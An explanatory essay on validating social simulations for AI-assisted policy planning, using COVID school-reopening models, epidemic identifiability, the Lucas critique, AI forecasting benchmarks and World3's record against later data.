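# How far AI planners can trust simulations of society

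## What would an AI planner use a simulation of society for, and what does it mean to validate one?

A social simulation is a computer model or structured game meant to reproduce how a group of people or a whole society behaves over time. Governments, armies and researchers use such simulations to compare courses of action before committing to one, in fields such as epidemics, taxation, evacuation and war. Some such comparison is hard to avoid because, as Mulgan (2026) observes in *Knowledge Twins*, every part of any government relies on an explicit or implicit model of what its laws and spending will do. Simulating means writing that model down and running it. The planner is whoever then compares the policies and picks one, and can be a minister, a committee or an AI system.

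### The planner's loop

In April 2020, English schools admitted only vulnerable children and the children of key workers. To find a way to bring the others back, the Department for Education drew up nine options, ranging from staying shut to reopening fully, with partial returns, a fortnightly rota and a half-day rota in between. Four modelling groups scored the options, and *Modelling and behavioural science responses to scenarios for relaxing school closures* (Interdisciplinary Task and Finish Group on the Role of Children in Transmission, 2020) reported the scores to the government's emergency science advisers.

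The score was the change in R, the average number of people whom each infected person goes on to infect. An epidemic grows while R is above 1 and shrinks while it is below. Three of the groups started from surveys of who meets whom, which yield a table of how often people of each age meet people of every other age. The modellers put back the school contacts that an option would restore, weighted the table by how infectious children are, and worked out how fast infections would then multiply. (In mathematical terms, R is proportional to the weighted table's largest eigenvalue.) Dividing by the figure for closed schools gives the option's score, so that 1.05 means a 5 percent rise in R. Two of the models, one using the BBC Pandemic contact survey and the other an older European survey called POLYMOD, gave these scores among others:

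| Option | BBC survey, children as infectious as adults | BBC survey, children half as infectious | POLYMOD, children as infectious as adults | POLYMOD, children half as infectious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early years settings | 1.011 | 1.004 | 1.041 | 1.019 |
| All primary schools | 1.083 | 1.013 | 1.432 | 1.121 |
| All secondary schools | 1.096 | 1.016 | 1.524 | 1.135 |
| Fortnightly rota, all schools | 1.092 | 1.060 | 1.214 | 1.082 |
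| Full reopening | 1.257 | 1.132 | 1.684 | 1.244 |

With either survey, early years settings add least to R, and secondary schools add more than primary schools. But opening every primary school raises R less than the rota does with the BBC survey, and more with POLYMOD. A planner who chose whichever of the two raised R less would bring primary pupils back full-time using the BBC survey, but half of all pupils back using POLYMOD. A chart issued under the same title averages the models into a single bar per option, which hides this difference. The group did call its modelling of the rota the least robust part of the work.

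Scoring the options also led to a new one. In discussion, the modellers and behavioural scientists arrived at a weekly rota, which the Department had not proposed. It scored slightly better than the fortnightly one and looked easier on young children and working parents. A planner follows the same loop. It proposes a policy, simulates it, scores the result, then chooses or proposes again. According to *Pupils returning to primary schools in England during 2020*, ministers chose to bring back Reception, Year 1 and Year 6 from 1 June, which matched none of the nine options. When the Cabinet Office sent further proposals on 19 May, the group replied in its *Comments on sequencing of social distancing measures* (2020) that it had no time to model them.

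An AI system would most obviously add speed. RAND, an American policy research institute, tried a small version of the loop on a strategy against violent crime. RAND's *Could AI Help Improve How Public Policy Is Made?* (2025) describes how a language model redrafted the strategy, virtual stakeholders evaluated the new draft, and the cycle repeated. The resulting drafts were more detailed and closer to the evidence than what a single request to the model produced, though RAND considers them fit only to start a discussion. The loop scored each draft on how well it met its requirements, rather than on any effect on crime. The AI Economist, a research system that searched for tax schedules inside a simulated economy, scored the simulated outcomes.

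### Kinds of simulation

A system dynamics model tracks totals and the flows between them, with feedback and delay. The fourth school model, from the University of Warwick, is of this type, although epidemiologists would call it a compartmental model. It divides each age group into people who are susceptible to the virus, exposed, infected or resistant, and calculates the flow from each pool to the next. In the simplest version of such a model, the number of new infections per day is βSI/N, where S is the number of susceptible people, I the number infectious, N the population and β the transmission rate. New infections speed up the epidemic by increasing I, but eventually slow it by reducing S. World3, the global model of 1972, links population, capital and pollution in a similar way.

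An agent-based model simulates many individuals, and the overall result emerges from how they interact. *Simulation-Based Estimation of SARS-CoV-2 Infections Associated With School Closures* applies one to Ontario, with a million simulated residents, two school policies and three assumptions about restrictions outside schools. Because the model involves chance, the researchers ran each of the six combinations 100 times. With schools open, the median number of classrooms that had to close was 1,726 without community restrictions and 1,051 with them.

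In a game, human players supply the behaviour. Military games are called wargames. Civilian games are usually tabletop exercises, in which officials talk through their response to an unfolding emergency. For *WhatIf*, Li, Shirado and colleagues (2026) worked with a university safety team that used such exercises to help plan a graduation ceremony attended by about 12,000 people. The exercises helped the team agree on who does what, but gave it little idea of how the crowd would move.

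A learned simulator gets its behaviour from data through machine learning, whereas the other computer models follow rules that people wrote. The most discussed kind today uses language-model agents, which are simulated people whose answers and actions come from a large language model. WhatIf, the tool that Li and colleagues built for the safety team, has 12,278 of them. Each has a persona, companions and a limited view of nearby people, threats and exits. When that view changes, the language model produces a destination, a reason for it and sometimes a message to the companions, and conventional code then moves the crowd. Such agents are attractive because modellers who write rules must, as *LLM Powered Social Digital Twins* (2026) points out, anticipate and encode every factor that might sway a decision. The paper also notes that most work with language-model agents is not calibrated against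 observed behaviour.

### What governments do with them in 2026

Five emergency planners tried WhatIf on three evacuation scenarios. They used it to branch from one plan to another and to question agents that behaved unexpectedly, and they found weaknesses in their plans that they had not noticed. Li and colleagues explicitly say the tool is meant to aid shared reasoning, not to make predictions, and they have tested it only in that one setting.

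Singapore's government technology agency, GovTech, is about as cautious. Its app Echo, described in GovTech's *Before It Goes Public* (September 2026), shows a draft announcement to AI personas based on transcripts of real focus groups. In a trial on a wage-subsidy announcement, a persona of a small-business owner objected to the cost, while a "critical intellectual" wanted to know what would change once the subsidy ended. Officers are supposed to treat such reactions as "hypotheses, not conclusions" and take them to a real focus group. This caution seems wise, because Smith (2026), in *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, found that synthetic survey respondents exaggerate the differences between demographic groups.

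The case for going further starts from how badly governments choose policies without testing them. In *How AI can transform policymaking*, Gilbert (2026), a former member of the data science team at 10 Downing Street, takes as her main example the £3.7 billion reform of probation in England and Wales that began in 2014. The Ministry of Justice forecast £10.4 billion in economic benefits and, without a pilot, handed low- and medium-risk offenders to 21 private companies, paid partly by results. The share of offenders who reoffended fell slightly, but the number of offences per reoffender rose by 22 percent, and ending the contracts early cost another £467 million. Reoffending data take two years to arrive, so nobody had an early sign that the reform was failing. This is a strong argument for testing policies beforehand but a weaker one for simulating them, since Gilbert also holds that anyone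 working in probation could have explained why the scheme would fail. *Predicting the Future?* (Pignataro, 2026) reports that at a conference in 2025 Gilbert questioned the whole attempt to base policy on prediction.

Software does not pick a policy from simulated outcomes in any of these cases. A planner that did so would need a simulator that does much more than produce useful surprises.

### Verification, calibration and validation

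Verification means checking that the program computes what its designers intended. *Generalizing Concepts and Methods of Verification, Validation, and Accreditation* (Davis 1992), a RAND study for the Pentagon, lists errors it catches, such as divisions by zero, wrong units, and a force ratio that the designer meant for front-line troops but the programmer also applied to the reserves. Verification of a complex model is always partial, because nobody can run the program on every combination of inputs. In a related error, the published paper with the school scores mislabelled the optimistic and pessimistic versions of the rota, and the Department for Education's *Explanatory note on SAGE paper* corrected the labels.

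Calibrating a model means adjusting its parameters until its output matches known data. *The impact of school reopening on the spread of COVID-19 in England* calibrates its model separately for seven regions, using four data series for each: new hospital admissions, occupied hospital beds, occupied intensive-care beds and deaths. It uses Markov chain Monte Carlo, which samples parameter values in proportion to how plausible the data make them, and so gives a range of values for each region instead of one best guess. The paper then uses the calibrated model to compare eight ways of reopening schools, including the one the government had chosen. A close match to the calibration data is weak evidence that the model is right, because the parameters were adjusted to produce that match.

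Validation means checking, against evidence that played no part in building the model, that it is accurate enough for a stated use. Official definitions all refer to use but differ in emphasis. Davis defines validation as determining how far, and in what manner, a model accurately represents the real world "from the perspective of the intended uses", and how much confidence that judgement deserves. *The AQuA Book* (2025), from the British Government Analysis Function, defines it as ensuring that an analysis meets its users' needs. Davis's definition is more useful to a planner, because users can be satisfied with a model that is wrong.

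Every model leaves things out, and whether an omission matters depends on the question. The school models may well have been good enough to show that reopening secondary schools would spread more infection than reopening primary schools, but not to show whether R would stay below 1, and they did not include lost learning. Their validity can therefore be judged only for a particular decision. The accuracy needed also depends on the decision. A 30 percent error is harmless when one option does ten times as well as another, but it can lead to the wrong choice between options that differ by 5 percent.

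Davis adds that a model may explain events after the fact (descriptive validity), contain the right parts and processes (structural validity), or predict (predictive validity), and that it can have any one of these without the others. Prehistoric people could predict the sunrise without knowing any astronomy. A good combat model may explain a battle afterwards but be useless for predicting it, because the results depend on the enemy's fighting quality, which nobody knew beforehand. Davis therefore wanted official approval of a model for a whole class of uses to be provisional, and criticised organisations that insist on an approved model even when it does not suit the study. The Government Analysis Function likewise warns that a model may need checking again when it is reused. For machine learning and other black boxes, whose workings analysts cannot easily inspect, it puts more weight on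 having experts in the field test the outputs.

### Forecast, projection and policy effect

A planner can use the same simulation to answer several questions, and a good answer to one may be a poor answer to another. A forecast describes what will happen. A projection describes what would happen under stated assumptions. A policy effect is the difference between what happens under a policy and what would have happened without it.

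The school scores were estimates of policy effects under assumptions. The Department for Education stressed that they did not predict R. In its hypothetical example, a score of 1.05 would raise R from 0.7 to 0.735. A planner may need to know the level of R as well as the policy's effect on it, because the epidemic grows when R is above 1. If R starts at 0.7 and children are as infectious as adults, full reopening raises it to 0.88 using the BBC survey, so the epidemic keeps shrinking, but to 1.18 using POLYMOD, so it grows.

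For a choice between policies, though, the effect usually matters most. Let Y(a) be the number of infections in July if the government adopts policy a, and Y(b) the number if it adopts b. The policy effect is Y(a) − Y(b). A model that overstates both numbers by 10,000 still gets the effect exactly right. Another model may predict Y(a) precisely but be far off on Y(b), and so get the effect wrong. If the government adopts a, July's figures will match that model's prediction, and nobody will be able to observe its error on Y(b) because policy b was never adopted.

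Luo, Arora and Guirado (2026), in *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy*, conclude that scoring predictions against outcomes, the standard test in machine learning, does not work for policy simulations. This is slightly overstated, because a trial that gives a policy to some places and withholds it from others does reveal an average effect to compare with the prediction. Governments seldom have such a trial. In May 2020 the Children's Task and Finish Group advised a less rigorous approach, relaxing restrictions one at a time with enough time between changes to see the effect of each.

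### Where the uncertainty comes from

Parameters are the numbers inside a model, and some of them are poorly known. In April 2020 nobody knew how infectious children were. With POLYMOD, full reopening raised R by 68 percent if children were as infectious as adults and by 7.5 percent if they were a quarter as infectious. A modeller can handle this kind of uncertainty by running the model over the plausible range, as the four groups did, and better data will narrow that range.

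Model structure is what a model includes and how its parts connect. When young children go back to school, some of their parents go back to work and meet other people there. The school scores left this out, so the Department for Education thought the full effect of reopening was likely to be higher than the models' estimate of the direct effect. Changing the value for children's infectiousness can't correct this omission; somebody has to notice it and rebuild the model. Comparing models that are built differently gives some warning of such problems. SPI-M-O (2020), the government's committee of epidemic modellers, had compared two agent-based models of school closures with one compartmental model that February, and found that their results were similar in some ways and different in others. Even when models agree, they may all omit the same thing.

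The scenario is everything that the modeller takes as given about the world outside the model. For schools, it was mainly whether the public would keep distancing. In the model from Bristol and Exeter, full reopening raised R by 58 percent if adherence to the other restrictions stayed at 95 percent. If adherence fell to 30 percent, R more than doubled even with schools still shut. So in this model, public adherence, which the education ministry could not control, mattered more than the ministry's decision about reopening. The Task and Finish Group expected a few months of data to settle some of its other doubts, such as the role of children in transmission, but it thought that people's response to a new threat would always be hard to predict.

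## If a model fits the past, why can it still be wrong about a policy?

Many models can reproduce the same past and still disagree about what a policy would do. Modellers call this equifinality. It appears even in the simplest epidemic model, fitted carefully to perfect case counts.

### Two epidemics with the same growth rate

Early in an epidemic, when nearly everyone is susceptible, each infectious person infects β others per day and recovers at a rate of γ per day, so the number of infectious people grows at the rate β − γ. Modelers can estimate this difference quickly from case counts. *A modified Susceptible-Infected-Recovered model for observed under-reported incidence data* shows that they can do so even when doctors detect only some of the cases, as long as the share detected stays constant. But they can't estimate β and γ separately from early counts alone.

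Suppose that a government facing one of the two epidemics below halves transmission, for example by closing workplaces.

| | Epidemic A | Epidemic B |
|---|---|---|
| Transmission rate (β), per day | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Recovery rate (γ), per day | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Growth rate before the policy | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Growth rate after halving transmission | 0.05 | −0.05 |
| Infectious people 30 days later, starting from 1,000 | about 4,500 | about 220 |

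Before the policy, both epidemics double every three and a half days, so either pair of rates fits the counts equally well. Halving transmission lowers A's growth rate by 0.15 but B's by 0.25. A planner using A's rates would therefore think the policy too weak, while one using B's would think it sufficient.

More data improve a model's estimates, but slowly. In *Accurately summarizing an outbreak using epidemiological models takes time*, Case, Young and Hébert-Dufresne (2023) simulated an outbreak with known parameters and calculated how much a researcher would learn from daily counts with little noise. After five days of counts, the true growth rate was more than 25 times as probable as it was before any data. Of the eight quantities they studied, the transmission rate was the hardest to learn. They conclude that the model forecasts the timing and height of the peak better than it estimates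 the mechanisms an intervention acts on. Mild outbreaks were generally harder to learn from than severe ones, so a successful policy also makes its own effect harder to estimate.

Governments faced this problem in the West African Ebola epidemic of 2014. People caught Ebola from living patients and from the bodies of the dead, often at funerals, and governments needed to know how much safe burials would achieve. *Post-death Transmission of Ebola* (Weitz and Dushoff, 2014) models both routes. In three versions of the model with exactly the same early growth, living patients transmit at rates of 0.05, 0.15 and 0.25 per day, and the dead account for the rest. Patients stay infectious for six days before they recover or die, so if safe burials stopped all transmission from the dead, each patient would infect 0.3, 0.9 and 1.5 other people respectively. Safe burials alone would therefore end the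 epidemic in the first two versions but not in the third. Weitz and Dushoff also found that very different mixtures of the two routes fitted the actual case counts from Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone equally well.

Economic models have the same problem. *Surprising Comparative Properties of Monetary Models* (Taylor and Wieland, 2009) compared three models of the American economy. They gave similar estimates of the effect of an unexpected change in the central bank's interest rate, but the best responses to other kinds of shock differed widely between them. Some interest-rate rules that were optimal in one model were not robust across the others. Taylor and Wieland found more robust rules by minimising the average loss across all three models. This seems a sensible approach for a planner who can't tell which model is right.

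### When people adapt to the policy

In the epidemic example, the planner doesn't know two fixed numbers. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), the economist Robert Lucas described a worse problem, in which the policy itself changes the numbers. The economic models of the time predicted the economy's next state from its current state, the government's policy and parameters estimated from past data. To evaluate a new policy, economists changed the policy input, kept the parameters and ran the model again. But the parameters summarise how people behave, which depends partly on what they expect the government to do. A new policy may change those expectations, and therefore the parameters. Economists call this argument the Lucas critique.

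One of his examples is a tax credit for firms that buy equipment. The standard estimates treated every tax change as permanent, whereas governments meant such credits to be temporary, to encourage investment in a slump. Firms that expect a credit to lapse have a reason to buy while it lasts. Lucas considered a credit that is typically off for five years and then on for one. In his simplified industry, switching it on raises the capital that firms want to hold by

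(1 + r + q(1 − δ)) / (r + δ)

times as much as a permanent credit of the same size would. Here r is the annual cost of capital (0.14), δ is the rate at which equipment wears out (0.15), and q is the chance that an absent credit returns the next year (one in five). The ratio is about 4.5. Lucas thought that realistic delays in investment would bring it down somewhat. Even so, an economist whose model fitted decades of permanent tax changes could be wrong by a large multiple about a temporary one.

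Lucas's best-known example is the Phillips curve, the tendency in past data for unemployment to be low when inflation is high. In his model, firms produce more when they mistake a general rise in prices for a rise in the price of their own product. As long as average inflation stays steady, the data appear to show a stable trade-off between inflation and output. If the government then raises inflation permanently, firms come to expect it and the extra output disappears, but a simulation based on the old curve would still predict it. Past data may not even settle whether firms behave this way. In *The Observational Equivalence of Natural and Unnatural Rate Theories of Macroeconomics*, Sargent (1975) argued that theories with opposite policy implications can fit the same data.

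Lucas accepted that the models forecast well in the short term. Forecasters adjusted their equations whenever recent errors ran in one direction, which kept the forecasts accurate for the next few quarters. These adjustments followed gradual changes in people's behaviour without explaining them, so Lucas thought the forecasts' success was no evidence that the models could compare policies.

The critique shows that parameters can change with policy, but how much they change depends on the parameter and the policy. A government announcement will not change a disease's recovery rate, but it may change the transmission rate, which depends on how people behave. Keynesian economists doubted that the critique explained why inflation and unemployment rose together in the 1970s.

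Lucas's remedy was for governments to follow stable, well-understood rules. Economists could then learn from past rule changes how behaviour varies with the rule. Policymakers who want to forecast how citizens will respond, he wrote, "must take the latter into their confidence". Grossman's *Counterfactuals, Forecasts, and Choice-Theoretic Modelling of Policy* relays an objection from Cooley, LeRoy and Raymon, who showed that this strategy is open to the same critique, because people who think ahead about policy would presumably also expect the government to change its rules from time to time. The remedy also offers little help with improvised or novel policies, and Lucas saw no reason to hope for accurate forecasts of their effects. This matters for AI planners because part of their appeal is that they might propose something nobody has tried.

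### Can anyone prove a model right?

Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994), in *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences*, argued that nobody can prove a model of the world true. They were writing mainly about models of groundwater and rock chemistry, which the American government was using to judge whether a site in Nevada could safely hold nuclear waste, but they expected the argument to apply to economic models too. Proof is possible only in a closed system such as mathematics, where everything that bears on the result is specified. A model of the world is open because its inputs are incomplete, its measurements rest on further assumptions, and things it leaves out can affect the result. If a prediction fails, it is often unclear which assumption is wrong, and if it succeeds, two errors may have cancelled out. A good fit doesn't prove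 that a model is true, just as a wet street doesn't prove that it has rained, since somebody may have been washing a car.

Oreskes and colleagues also criticised a common test in hydrology, in which modellers calibrate a model on one part of the data and then "verify" it on the rest. The model usually fits the second part badly, so the modellers adjust it again, which turns the test data into more calibration data. Recalibrating World3 to later decades carries the same risk. Oreskes and colleagues cite a review of five groundwater models that researchers had later compared with what happened. None had predicted the future accurately, typically because the modellers had either misunderstood the system or failed to foresee a change in outside conditions. Oreskes and colleagues concluded that evidence can only partly confirm a model, and that models are mainly useful for guiding further study.

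Parker (2020), in *Model Evaluation*, shares the worry about overconfidence but thinks that even "confirming" a model is the wrong aim. Modellers usually know from the start that their model is false, because they simplified it on purpose. Like Davis, Parker would ask whether a model is adequate for a purpose, but would also consider who uses it, how, and in what circumstances. For example, with a storm-surge model, American forecasters might reliably predict whether the sea will pass a dangerous level in the next 48 hours, in a climate like today's.

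Parker's view is more useful to a planner, who has to act on some model. It is also demanding, because a model's past successes may have little to do with the planner's purpose. A model with A's rates is adequate for predicting next week's cases in epidemic B, as long as policy stays the same, but inadequate for deciding whether to close workplaces.

### Evidence that separates rival models

A planner choosing between models that fit the same history needs to measure something that differs between them. For the two epidemics, the quickest option would be to study how long patients stay infectious, which averages ten days in A and just over three in B. That duration gives the recovery rate, which the planner can combine with the growth rate to calculate the transmission rate.

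A model can be tested against several independent patterns at once, such as an epidemic's growth rate and its final size. *On Parameter Identifiability in Network-Based Epidemic Models* shows that in the simple model these two together determine both of the model's rates. Without any intervention, A would eventually infect about 94 percent of the population and B about 68 percent. But the final size is known only once the epidemic is over, and using it may introduce new unknowns. *Identifiability in Epidemic Models with Prior Immunity and Under-Reporting* finds that if nobody knows how many cases go unreported or how many people were immune at the start, different combinations of parameters yield the same growth rate and the same reported size. If doctors reported only 72 percent of the cases in A, its reported size would match that of B with full reporting.

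For Ebola, the second pattern came from contact tracing. Of 701 patients, 67 reported contact only with people who had died of the disease, and another 148 reported contact with both the living and the dead. Weitz and Dushoff judged this consistent with 10 to 30 percent of cases coming from the dead. That favours the version in which safe burials alone would not have stopped the epidemic, although they warned that the true share could lie outside this range if many people were infected at single funerals. Evidence about mechanisms is the most useful kind for an untried policy, because it can carry over to any policy that leaves those mechanisms intact. Lucas raised the question of whether a policy does leave them intact.

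A randomised trial can estimate a policy's average effect without a model of the mechanism. Chance decides who gets the policy, so the groups differ only by luck, and the difference in their outcomes estimates the effect. A trial can also help choose between rival models. If randomly chosen towns halved transmission and travel between towns were negligible, their new growth rate g would give the original transmission rate, because β = 2(0.2 − g). However, the estimate is specific to the people, period and version of the policy in the trial. A two-year trial of an investment credit, for example, would measure how firms respond to a temporary credit. A national policy may also change wages, prices and infections elsewhere, which a small trial leaves mostly unchanged.

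In a natural experiment, a border, a cut-off date or some other accident divides people into groups, roughly as random assignment does in a trial. Because the policy is real, it may cover a whole region and last for years, long enough for people to adapt to it. But because nobody randomised the groups, analysts have to argue that the groups would have fared alike without the policy. They can also study only policies that some government has adopted. The findings therefore apply best to a new policy that resembles the old one and affects similar people.

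Recording predictions in advance stops modellers from adjusting the model after they have seen the answer. But recorded predictions can only distinguish between models that predict different things, so forecasts of next week's cases under an unchanged policy would not tell A from B. Modellers should therefore record each model's prediction of a policy change's effects just before the change. A correct prediction is then evidence for using the model for similar changes, though weaker evidence if other things changed at the same time or if publishing the prediction affected the outcome.

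Before any of these checks, simulations built from language models need a test of whether their results change when the same information is presented differently. In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) had language-model agents play ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if they cooperate. Changing the layout of an agent's persona, while keeping its meaning, shifted the rate of cooperation by as much as 76 percentage points with one model and by 1 point with another. Ye and colleagues want the strictest checks of this kind for claims about policy. A simulation that passes them gives stable results, but those results can still be wrong.

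### AI systems that forecast well

AI systems now predict events about as well as professional forecasters. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared a team of ten professionals from Metaculus, a forecasting platform, with a team of the ten best AI bots. The professionals won by 0.26 points per question, a gap too small to distinguish from chance (p = 0.935). They had led by 20.03 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026. Four of the ten professionals still finished ahead of every bot.

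Other results support this. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that AI agents held five of the top ten places in the Metaculus Cup in August 2026. De Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, had written a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best people on social and political questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports likely parity, on a separate benchmark, with a group of forecasters who have exceptional records. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human scores date from 2024. Good Judgment has an interest here, since its business is human forecasting, but the objection is fair. It does little to weaken the Metaculus result, because people and bots answered the same questions in the same season.

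Forecasting skill of this kind is useful to a government, but it does not show that a system knows what policies do, because the questions are about what will happen. Typical questions in the spring round were how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in a quarter and whether OpenAI would file for a stock-market listing by a certain date. A forecaster can answer such questions well by extrapolating trends or copying someone else. *The Copier Line* calculates that none of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench demonstrably beat the market price they had been shown, and that 442 would have scored better by repeating it, which takes no understanding of causes.

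Comparing forecasts made under each policy can still mislead a planner about which policy is better. Suppose that half of all outbreaks are severe, and that closing schools cuts deaths by a fifth, from 1,000 to 800 in a severe outbreak and from 100 to 80 in a mild one. Governments close schools in nine out of ten severe outbreaks but only one out of ten mild ones. If a forecaster knows only that schools will close, the best forecast is 728 deaths, because the outbreak is probably severe. If the forecaster knows only that schools will stay open, it is 190, because the outbreak is probably mild. Both forecasts are correct on average, but a planner who treated the difference between them as the effect of closing schools would wrongly conclude that closing schools increases deaths, and would keep them open.

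An AI system may well understand more about causes than its forecasting record can show. A fairer test would be to give it the designs of randomised trials whose results nobody has seen yet and score how well it predicts the difference between the groups.

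## Have fifty years of data borne out World3?

*The Limits to Growth* (1972) is the best-known attempt to simulate the world's future. A team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology wrote it for the Club of Rome, an international group concerned with global problems. In most runs of their model, World3, growth ended in collapse during the 21st century unless people changed course. Several researchers have since compared the model with data and reported a good fit. But many models can fit the same past, so a good fit supports the forecast of collapse only if the data test the part of World3 that produces it.

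### How growth turns into collapse

World3 is a system dynamics model that simulates the world as a single unit from 1900 to 2100. Its main stocks are population, industrial capital (factories and machines), farmland, non-renewable resources and persistent pollution. Two feedbacks drive growth: more people have more children, and more industrial capital produces more output, some of which builds more capital. Other feedbacks limit growth. Industry uses up resources, and pollution from industry and farming eventually shortens lives and makes land less fertile.

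In the "standard run", also called business as usual, the team kept these relationships as they had been from 1900 to 1970. Growth ends there because resources become expensive to obtain. WorldDynamics, a reimplementation of the model, gives industrial output as

capital × (1 − f) × u / k

Here f is the share of capital tied up in obtaining resources, u is the share of capacity in use, and k is the capital needed for each unit of yearly output, by default 3. According to Wolfram's *S_Avg_Life_Ind_Cap*, a reference page for another version of World3, industrial capital lasts 14 years, so a fourteenth of it wears out each year. According to Turner (2008), *A Comparison of the Limits to Growth with Thirty Years of Reality*, f stays at 5 percent until nearly half the resources are gone, then climbs steeply, reaching 60 percent when a quarter remain. At full capacity, industry therefore has to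 reinvest about 23 percent of its output to replace worn-out capital in the early decades, and about 54 percent when a quarter of the resources remain.

Industry can't keep up that investment and also supply farms and hospitals. Capital starts to shrink, which cuts output and therefore the next year's investment. Food production falls because it depends on industrial inputs, and health services decline too. Births and deaths respond to worsening conditions only after long delays, so by this point population has overshot, or grown beyond what the remaining resources can support. The death rate rises and population falls.

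Three other scenarios matter here. "Business as usual 2" doubles the initial resources, so industry grows for longer, until runaway pollution ends growth a few decades later, as American Scientist's *Computation and the Human Predicament* describes. "Comprehensive technology" assumes effectively unlimited resources, recycling, pollution control and doubled crop yields, which delay the collapse until late in the century. "Stabilised world" adds two-child families and a deliberate limit on industrial growth. In the 1972 book, it is the only one of the four scenarios that avoids a collapse.

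### What the authors claimed, and what their critics said

*The Limits to Growth* describes its graphs as "indications of the system's behavioral tendencies only", not exact predictions for any year. It does claim that growth would end before 2100 if nothing major changed. Because that projection is conditional, a standard run that failed to come true would not count against the model if the warning had changed policy.

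In every scenario in *The Limits to Growth*, the world was still growing in 2000, but critics have often wrongly claimed that the book predicted resources would run out, or the world would collapse, by then. Turner found that some critics had quoted a column in the book showing how long known reserves would last and ignored the next column, which allowed for larger reserves.

A more serious criticism came from the economist William Nordhaus, who complained in 1973 that the relationships in such models did not come from data. He was writing mainly about World2, an earlier model by Jay Forrester, the founder of system dynamics. *Update to Limits to Growth* (Branderhorst, 2020), a Harvard master's thesis, relays the reply from Forrester and two colleagues. They said that Nordhaus had examined equations in isolation and ignored the feedbacks between them. They also said that modellers had used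 historical data to set the numbers, although they had not estimated them with econometrics. This answers the charge that the models used no data, but quite different relationships might have matched the data just as well.

In *Models of Doom* (1973), Cole and colleagues at the University of Sussex argued that World3 gave too little weight to people's ability to invent solutions. They also judged it inadequate by the standards of linear modelling. The system dynamics specialist John Sterman later replied that those are the wrong standards for a model built on feedback. The economists Carl Kaysen and Robert Solow objected that World3 has no prices, though scarcity should raise the price of resources and push firms towards substitutes. The modellers pointed out that the comprehensive technology scenario assumes far faster progress than history shows and still ends in decline. Herrington (2021),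 in *Update to limits to growth*, adds that actual prices don't reflect the full cost of pollution and depletion, and puts fossil fuel subsidies at 6.4 percent of world output.

The critics were closer to the truth about fossil fuels. By about 1990 it was clear that fossil fuels were more plentiful than the standard run assumed. Jørgen Randers, one of the original authors, then argued that pollution, especially greenhouse gases, would end growth instead. World3 allows for this, because relaxing one limit lets growth continue until it meets another. The main disagreement is over whether technology can keep relaxing the limits fast enough. The 1972 model can't settle that, because the pace of technical progress is one of its inputs.

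Vermeulen and de Jongh (1976) and de Jongh (1978) found that fairly small changes in some parameters could greatly alter a scenario. Branderhorst reports that Turner later repeated their changes and confirmed the sensitivity, but still got overshoot and collapse. Turner's result is a good defence of the general pattern, but it is less useful to a planner deciding how much to spend on preventing a collapse, since that depends partly on when the collapse would come.

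### How far had the scenarios separated?

The cleanest test uses the scenarios as first published, because the team had calibrated the model only on data up to 1970. Turner compared three of them with data for 1970 to 2000. Branderhorst repeated the comparison with data that mostly ended between 2016 and 2018. The table shows the percentage by which each scenario was above or below the data at the end of the period. Ranges reflect different measures of the same variable.

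| | Standard run, 2000 | Comprehensive technology, 2000 | Stabilised world, 2000 | Standard run, late 2010s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 0 | 0 | −25 | −7 |
| Birth rate | +15 | +5 | −30 | +1 |
| Death rate | +40 | −10 | 0 | +27 |
| Food per person | −5 | +100 | +25 | −9 |
| Industrial output per person | +5 | +35 | +10 | −12 to +10 |
| Services per person | −5 to +30 | +35 to +80 | +45 to +90 | −18 to +8 |
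| Pollution | +15 | −55 | −55 | −21 to +78 |
| Resources remaining | −25 to −5 | 0 to +30 | −10 to +20 | −45 to −27 |

The standard run clearly fitted best in 2000. In Turner's last update, from 2014, it was still the closest scenario for six variables, against three for comprehensive technology and one for the stabilised world. With Branderhorst's newer data, comprehensive technology was closest for four variables, the standard run for three and the stabilised world for one.

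By 2000 the scenarios had diverged considerably, but mainly because two of them assume that the world adopted sweeping new policies in 1975. The data show that it didn't, but not what those policies would have achieved, which is what a planner would want to know. Turner accepts that the comparison tests the scenarios as much as the model.

We could use the data to distinguish collapse from continued growth only if they covered a period when the limits were having an effect. In World3's standard run, about 70 percent of resources remained in 2000, so obtaining them still took only 5 percent of industrial capital. Pollution had roughly tripled since 1970, but this shortened lives by only about 0.2 percent. A version of World3 without either limit would therefore have fitted the data from 1970 to 2000 about as well.

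Turner argues that the fit still partly validates the model, because its sectors are so interlinked that a serious flaw in one would show up in the others. But the standard run matched population in 2000 only because its errors in births and deaths cancelled out. Oreskes and colleagues warned that this is one way a wrong model can predict correctly. Turner sees "considerable but not complete confirmation" of overshoot and collapse, which seems too strong for data from before either limit mattered. None of the comparisons includes a simple benchmark, such as extending the trends of 1970, so it is hard to know how impressive the fit is.

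The later data are a harder test because they are the first to bear on the standard run's turning point, and they suggest that it turns too early. Over the last five years of Branderhorst's data, industrial output per person in the standard run still matched the real level but had almost stopped growing, rising only about a tenth as fast as in reality. The standard run also had 27 to 45 percent less of its resources left than the estimates for the real world, and resource scarcity causes its collapse.

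Herrington, who wrote the thesis under the name Branderhorst, based the published article on the 2004 version of World3 and compared ten variables with all four scenarios. A scenario counted as a closest fit if no other scenario was closer and it was within set limits for both level and rate of change. Tied scenarios all counted. Comprehensive technology had seven closest fits, business as usual 2 had six, business as usual had four and the stabilised world had three. No scenario met the standard for food or for the ecological footprint, a measure of human demand on nature.

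These differences are small. Population was 5 percent too low in the two leading scenarios, 6 percent in business as usual and 11 percent in the stabilised world. Comprehensive technology gained one of its points because its error in the growth of human welfare was 40 percent, within the limit of 50. Business as usual 2 missed that point with an error of 62 percent. Yet in the 2004 version, comprehensive technology leads to a moderate decline and business as usual 2 leads to collapse. Herrington acknowledges that the two hardly differ before 2020, and that a few more years of data could change the ranking. The stabilised world had little time to diverge, since its policies start only in 2002.

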